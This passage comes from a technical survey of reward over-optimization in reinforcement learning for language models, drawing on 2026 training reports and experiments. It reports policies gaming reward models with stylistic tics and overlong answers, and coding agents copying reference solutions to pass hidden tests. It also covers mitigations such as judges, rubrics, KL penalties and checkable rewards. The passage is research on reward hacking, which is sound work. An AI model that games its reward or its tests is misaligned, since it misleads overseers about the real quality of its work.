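In several experiments from 2026, researchers trained a policy and tracked its quality with a separate measure. In the experiment closest to standard RLHF, described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as a mental health counselor, using a reward model that had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward model's score kept rising over 200 training steps, but the policy's score on MindEval, a benchmark of counseling conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. In a similar run on short stories, with a reward model that had learned from readers' preferences, the policy's score on a writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8.

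The exploited habits were mostly stylistic. About 60% of the counselor's replies eventually started with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. On MindEval, the average score for clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54, while the score for natural, unformulaic communication fell from 3.29 to 2.52. Language models graded the responses, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the counseling scores also fell with other judges.

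Baldo and colleagues then added about 15,000 comparisons that favored responses without these habits and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. In a new run, the MindEval score again rose and then fell, but the responses showed mostly different habits. We would expect this if the reward model had many blind spots and the new data removed only those that training had already exposed.

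The same pattern appears when a language model grades responses against a checklist. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded responses to a separate set of questions. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over the last 200 of 600 steps, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same responses climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score Claude gave fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%. If the training grader were only too generous by a fixed amount, the two graders' scores would have risen and fallen together.

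A hand-written reward can fail much faster because it may have little to do with quality from the start. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward formula that counted case citations, legal jargon and words. The reward rose steadily, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7.2%.

Nearly all of this drop came from missing answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and generation stopped at 256 tokens, but the formula kept rewarding length up to about 308 words, more than 256 tokens can hold. By the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, so the limit may have cut off many of the answers. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training,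 but the 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers.

The study clearly shows a policy learning exactly what the formula rewards. It provides little evidence about how quickly learned reward models fail, because this formula never measured correctness and the study had only one training run. A larger token limit would show whether the policy had learned to avoid answering or just reached the limit before it could answer.

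A training run can finish without over-optimization setting in. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a language model, Beam, with a generative reward model that compared Beam's responses with those of a fixed opponent. With the first version of the recipe, quality on a held-out test peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. With the second, quality leveled off early. With the final version, it rose throughout training. The test predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with another model, GLM 5.2, close to the 56.3% win rate from human raters.

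## How do these limits shape the design of a training run?

Developers can't remove the limits on computation, accuracy and information, so they design training runs around them. Each remedy requires extra resources, usually computing time or labels, and solves only part of the problem.

| Limit | Design choice | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling is slow and noisy | 5 to 16 rollouts per prompt | Rare good responses still go unsampled |
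| | Dropping prompts whose rollouts all score alike | Can remove hard prompts the policy might have learned |
| | Stopping responses early | Early scores are unreliable |
| Scores contain errors | A judge built from the policy's own model family | Judge and policy can share blind spots |
| | Retraining on the policy's current outputs | The policy finds other errors |
| | Several reward models or repeated votes | Shared errors remain |
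| | KL penalty and early stopping | Both also limit real improvement |
| One score says little about a long response | Judges that reason first, written rubrics | Slower, and policies still exploit them |
| | Programs that check the answer | They cover only what the program tests |

Three open training reports show these choices in practice. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes models from the Allen Institute for AI, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describe models from the chipmaker Nvidia. All three reports use versions of GRPO.

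| Training run | Prompts per step | Rollouts per prompt | Longest response, in tokens | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 64 | 8 | 32,768 | Programs for 80% of prompts, a judge for the rest |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 128 | 8 | 32,768 | Same as the 7B model |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, checkable tasks | 128 | 16 | 49K | Mostly programs, judges for some tasks |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, RLHF | 128 | 16 | 49K | A judge trained on human preferences |
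| Nemotron 3 Ultra, main stage | 512 | 16 | 48K, later 64K | Checks for many kinds of task |

### How many rollouts per prompt?

More rollouts per prompt give a more precise baseline and a better chance of sampling a rare good response, but they take longer to generate. In tests for *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), using 10 rollouts per prompt instead of 5 gave higher rewards but made training take 70% longer, and the final run used 5.

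*sGPO* (2026) proposes matching the group size to the difficulty of the prompt. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the method samples about $1/p$ responses, which gives one success on average. A lone success in a group of $G$ gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, the largest that GRPO can give. But many groups still have no success. For $p=1/8$, this happens in 34% of groups of eight.

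Larger groups also dilute scoring errors. *SetGRPO* (2026) conjectures that changing one response's score alters the weight of every response in its group. This follows from how GRPO computes the advantage. Suppose a judge overrates one response in a group of eight by 0.8 points. The group mean rises by 0.1, so the other seven advantages fall by 0.1, even though those responses were scored correctly. In a group of 16, they would fall by only 0.05.

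Tied groups, in which all responses get the same score, are a larger waste. In *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026), most groups were tied with eight rollouts per prompt. The Olmo team drops tied groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups whose responses got different scores. If the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, this barely changes the expected direction of the gradient. The tied groups would have added zero to the gradient, so replacing them mainly makes the update larger and less noisy.

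Removing prompts before training is a bigger intervention, because it changes what the policy trains on. For the 7B model, the Olmo team sampled eight responses to each prompt and removed prompts that the model solved more than five times. Nvidia removed only prompts that Nemotron 3 Nano solved every time, then moved from easier to harder prompts during training. The NebulaExp team also removed prompts that its model never solved.

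That last rule can discard prompts the policy could learn from. A filter based on eight attempts would remove about two-thirds of the prompts that the policy solves 5% of the time. This saves computation, but it also leaves fewer rare successes to train on.

Dropping a tied group after generating it doesn't recover the time spent. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared simple filtering at 16 rollouts per prompt with a method that adapts the number of rollouts, and found that filtering was less efficient and gave worse results. Another option is to predict which prompts will be useful, but *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* found that such predictions get worse as the policy changes.

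### Where does the time go?

Writing responses usually takes longer than scoring them and updating the policy combined. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier measurements in which writing took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time per training step. In its own runs, the share was 49%, or 58% with long reasoning. *EfficientRollout* (2026) measured an average of 64% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In *TAILROLL* (2026), with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, writing took 62% of a 3,135-second step. The share can be higher still for agents that act over many turns, and *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports about 95% for simulated household tasks.

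The Olmo team writes responses and updates the policy at the same time, on separate chips. In one of its main runs, a step took 1,000 seconds, but the update needed only 125. *Olmo 3* estimates that writing responses used about 14 times as much computation as training for the 7B model and 5 times as much for the 32B model. The 32B figure looks too low. That run had 2.5 times as many chips for writing as for training, and the training chips were idle 75% of the time, which implies a factor of 10. The same calculation for the 7B model gives 14, which matches the paper's estimate.

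A few very long responses cause much of the delay. In one step measured in *EfficientRollout*, half of the responses finished within 13 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last one took 88 seconds. A system that waits for the whole batch leaves most of its capacity idle during that time. The Olmo team starts a new response as soon as another ends. It also updates the policy's weights while responses are in progress, which made generation up to four times as fast. But this means an older version of the policy wrote part of each response, so the training loss has to correct for the mismatch.

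Nvidia speeds up response generation by having a small extra part of the network propose several tokens at once, which the full model then checks in a single pass. Proposing five tokens at a time made generation 1.46 times as fast for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the slowest responses sped up the most.

Scoring often takes a small part of the total training time, but this depends on the method. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) compared a simple majority vote over answers with a more elaborate way of computing rewards. The elaborate method increased scoring time from 0.40 to 19.22 seconds per step, or from 1% to 33% of the total.

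### Can training stop weak responses early?

Stopping a bad response halfway would save time if we could tell by then that it was bad. Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment* traces a public reward model's score through a short sentence. The score is −0.4 after "I love to walk", 2.3 after "I love to walk the dog", and −0.2 after a comma and one more word. According to the article, developers using PPO commonly give incomplete responses much less weight because the scores for these responses vary so much.

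The best reward model in Nikulkov's test ranked 60% of pairs correctly at the midpoint. If we used it to stop the lower-scoring half of the responses there, we would save a quarter of the tokens but also stop 40% of the responses that would have ended up in the better half. This estimate assumes that the midpoint scores and the final quality follow bell curves.

*Selective Rollout* has a more promising target. It stops a group of attempts partway through when it predicts that their rewards will tie, because a tied group contributes no gradient. Predicting a tie is a different problem from telling which response is better. But if the prediction is wrong, a useful group is lost.

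Any rule that drops unfinished responses can change how long the policy's responses are. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this problem in training that shares chips with more urgent jobs, which can interrupt it. If the software restarted every interrupted response from scratch, short responses would be more likely to finish, and the policy would learn to write shorter ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, therefore saves each token as the policy writes it and resumes from the last saved token.

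Leaving out responses that reach the length limit can lead a policy to write longer responses. Nvidia left them out when training Nemotron 3 Nano and found that this improved results on difficult reasoning tests. The Olmo team tried it in a separate set of runs but stopped, because the policy wrote longer responses on average when it never trained on overlong failures. Performance improved after the team stopped leaving them out, but the team had also raised the limit from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving those responses out.

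### Keeping the reward model accurate

*RewardBench 2* found that reward models worked better in PPO when they came from the same starting model as the policy. Two of the 2026 reports describe judges at least this closely related to their policies. Nvidia found that as policies became more capable, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller one, so it trained a judge from the fine-tuned version of Nemotron 3 Ultra itself. DeepSeek trains a single network to be both policy and judge. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this makes scoring robust and requires only a small set of human annotations.

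A judge as capable as the policy should detect more of its reward hacking. But if the policy has learned a false claim, a judge built from the same model will probably fail to flag it. Testing the policy with a judge from another model family, or with human evaluators, is a safeguard against this.

Retraining the reward model on the policy's current responses addresses a different problem, the policy's drift away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Nvidia trains its chat model in several rounds of RLHF. After each round, developers test the policy for weaknesses and collect data to address them. The reward model can follow written principles, so developers can change what it rewards without retraining it.

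*MetaRubric* (2026) makes a similar adjustment to a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. Between segments of training, it estimates the rubric's errors from at most 96 responses and changes the weights. Using so few responses takes little work, but the estimates are imprecise, since a percentage measured on 96 responses can have a standard error of five percentage points.

The evidence that retraining prevents over-optimization is weak. When Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model to stop rewarding the habits its policy had exploited, the next policy mostly developed different ones.

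### Several opinions and cautious scores

Scoring each response several times and averaging the scores also reduces errors, if the errors are independent. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) tested repeated votes from one judge on the original RewardBench. A majority vote of six raised the score from 87.0 to 89.6, which removed a fifth of the errors but took six times as much compute for judging.

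An ensemble, a set of separately trained reward models, can also show where the scores are uncertain. A cautious score subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$r_{\text{cautious}}=\bar r-k\,s$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average of the models' scores, $s$ is their standard deviation and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each model's zero point is arbitrary, so we should first subtract its average score for the prompt.

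Suppose three reward models score two responses. The first response gets 1, 1 and 1, and the second gets 4, 0 and 0. The second has the higher average, 1.33, but with $k=0.5$ its cautious score is only 0.39, below the first response's 1, so the first is preferred. This is the right result if the 4 is a mistake, but if the other two models missed a real strength, the policy loses a useful signal.

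Caution also doesn't help when all the models make the same mistake, because their scores then don't differ. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many biases, such as a bias toward longer responses.

### KL penalties and early stopping

The KL penalty is the traditional protection against over-optimization, but many recent runs leave it out. *Olmo 3* calls this common practice and reports that dropping the penalty let the policy change more without causing over-optimization or instability. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) lists no KL term for any of its five runs, and the rubric-based runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) don't use one.

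One plausible reason is that these runs rely more on verifiable rewards. A learned reward model is reliable only near its training data, while a program that compares an answer with a key works equally well on unfamiliar text. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) set the KL coefficient to zero for about 800 steps of RLHF with a learned reward model. Responses generally improved, though the models got worse at following strict instructions.

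Other teams keep the KL penalty. The NebulaExp team tested training with and without the penalty and kept it for the final run. *Focal Reward* (2026), which scores responses against rubrics, uses a coefficient of 0.001. This penalty is very light, since a KL divergence of 100 would lower the objective by only 0.1. Using a KL penalty also requires storing the reference policy and running it on every response.

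Early stopping takes almost no extra effort, but developers need a measure of quality separate from the reward to know when to stop. The final NebulaExp run stopped after about 300 steps, when the reward leveled off. Stopping at that point avoids wasted computation but may not prevent over-optimization, because quality can peak long before the reward does, as it did in the medical training run by Yang and colleagues.

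### Judges that reason before scoring

A generative judge can reason about a long response before scoring it. In *Long-form RewardBench*, these judges were more accurate when they compared responses than when they scored them one at a time.

For Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a judge. The judge reads two responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, rates each for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and gives a ranking score from 1 to 6. In training, it lost one point of reward for each point of difference between these three scores and the human labels, and 10 points for breaking the required format. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that accuracy rose steadily on two public benchmarks and an internal one.

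Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, too many to judge for every prompt. Nvidia instead arranges the responses in a ring and compares each with the next, which takes only 16 comparisons. Every response appears once in first position and once in second, which reduces any bias toward one position. The scores are somewhat less accurate than if every pair were compared, because each depends on only two judgments.

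Even so, going by the models' names, the Qwen3 judge uses about 22 billion parameters for each token and Nemotron 3 Nano about 3 billion, so judging a token takes roughly seven times as much compute as writing one.

The judge also received only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. As a result, the policy's reasoning grew rapidly during training, even on requests that didn't need much. Nvidia responded by adjusting each response's reward according to its length relative to the others in its group, treating reasoning and answers separately. In each case, the shortest response gained 0.5 points over the longest. The shortest one could earn another 0.5 if its quality score was in the top fifth. Verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

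Other runs use simpler length penalties. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the penalty starts at 4,096 tokens and grows to half a point at 8,192. One of the Nemotron 3.5 Super runs penalizes only long responses that score no better than their group's average. This second approach seems better suited to problems that need a lot of work.

A rubric makes a judge's task more specific by replacing "Which response is better?" with a list of criteria. *DeepSeek-V4* uses rubrics to guide scoring on tasks that are hard to verify. But a rubric can leave out important qualities, and a policy can learn to satisfy the listed criteria at the expense of the missing ones, as the earlier experiments on rubric-based reward hacking suggest.

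### When a program can check the answer

When a task has a definite answer, many developers avoid using a learned reward. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, using only rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek decided against a neural reward model because of the risk of reward hacking in large-scale training. DeepSeek also abandoned process reward models, partly because it would have had to keep retraining them.

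The Olmo team extended this approach beyond mathematics. Of the 104,869 prompts for its reasoning models, about 29% are math problems with an answer key, 22% are programming tasks with test cases and 29% are instructions whose constraints a program can check. The remaining 20% are general chat. The general-purpose model Qwen3 32B scores responses to these between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing them with a reference answer.

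Programs that check responses can also be wrong or incomplete. For several of the Olmo coding datasets, GPT-4.1 wrote both the solutions and the test cases. The team kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80% of the tests, then removed the tests the solution failed. If the solution and the tests share a mistake, a correct program will lose reward.

In one Nemotron 3 Nano task, the policy must summarize a document in a specified data format. The reward depends only on the format, so a false summary earns full marks if it is formatted correctly. Coding agents can also cheat by finding the reference solution and copying it to pass the hidden tests. To prevent this when training Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia deleted all later changes from each project's history and blocked commands that could download them.

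A policy can also get better at passing a check while getting worse in other ways. When the Olmo team trained only on checkable instructions, the policy got better at following them but scored lower on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality. Conversely, *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that RLHF with a learned reward model improved response quality but lowered scores on IFEval, a test of strict instruction following, partly because the responses people prefer don't always obey every constraint.

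Mixing the two kinds of reward seems to help. In the Olmo experiments, training on all domains together kept both scores high. Training rewards were lower than in single-domain runs, but test results were no worse, which the team interprets as less over-optimization. Each domain gets fewer updates in a mixed run, which could explain part of the difference. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) likewise found that training on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training in separate stages.

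### Where are learned reward models still used?

In open training reports from 2026, learned reward models mostly score chat, writing and other work that has no answer key. The older kind, which outputs a single number, is no longer the default for this work. DeepSeek has replaced it with a generative judge, and Nvidia uses a generative judge for chat. But it has not disappeared. Nvidia used one for Nemotron-Cascade in December 2025, and Baldo and colleagues trained reward models on preferences for counseling and short stories in 2026. These reports contain little information about what companies with closed models do.

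A general-purpose judge such as the one in the Olmo runs was not trained specifically on preference comparisons, but its scores are still a network's predictions of quality. Replacing a reward model with such a judge changes the kinds of errors in the scores but does not eliminate errors.

Rewards also shape the final model less directly than they used to. DeepSeek and Nvidia each train more than ten specialized models, largely with reinforcement learning, then use them as teachers for a single policy through on-policy distillation. This distillation makes it practical to sum over the whole vocabulary.

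DeepSeek and Nvidia disagree about whether the full sum is worth using. *DeepSeek-V4* uses all 100,000-plus probabilities at each position because estimates from the sampled token alone were noisy and often made training unstable. In preliminary tests for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, matching many or all of the teacher's probabilities did no better overall than using the sampled token, and did worse on some agent tasks. Nvidia suspects that a teacher's probabilities are less reliable after text the teacher would rarely write. If so, the full sum includes more of the teacher's errors.

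### A budget for one training step

Suppose a training step uses 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, the same numbers as in the main stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra. If the responses average 2,000 tokens, the policy writes

$$512\times16\times2{,}000=16{,}384{,}000$$

tokens and receives 8,192 scores. If each score is a pass or a fail, the whole step provides at most 8,192 bits of information about the reward, or one kilobyte.

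Suppose the policy and the reward model each have 7 billion parameters, and we have 64 chips that can each do $10^{15}$ operations a second. Reading or generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Generating is inefficient because tokens come one after another, so we assume it uses 5% of the chips' capacity, while scoring and updating use 40%. The calculation leaves out the prompts and the time spent moving data.

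| Stage | Operations | Share of operations | Time | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing responses | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 20% | 72 s | 67% |
| Scoring them | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 20% | 9 s | 8% |
| Updating the policy | 6.9 × 10¹⁷ | 60% | 27 s | 25% |
| Total | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 100% | 108 s | 100% |

Writing takes a fifth of the operations but two-thirds of the time, which is close to the measured shares for ordinary text. The share of time depends heavily on the assumed efficiency. In a small benchmark for *Olmo 3*, writing long responses used about 1% of the chips' capacity. At that rate, writing would take 91% of the time in this example.

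A KL penalty would add about 9 seconds for the reference policy's pass. If a generative judge of the same size made 16 comparisons per prompt in a ring and wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each, scoring would take 54 seconds instead of 9. Comparing all 120 pairs would take nearly seven minutes.

If half of the groups are tied, half of the responses give no reward gradient. Filling the batch with untied groups would require twice as many responses and add about 81 seconds. Even then, the gradient would probably be mostly noise, as it was for batches of this size in Li and colleagues' experiments.

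Longer responses require more tokens for each score. Training the 32B Olmo model used 128 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, with an average of 14,628 tokens per response. That works out to about 15 million tokens per step, nearly as many as in this example, but only 1,024 scores.

Scoring all 128,000 possible next tokens at every position would require about 2.1 trillion scores. Even with stored computations for each prefix, the 64 chips would need 13 days instead of 9 seconds.
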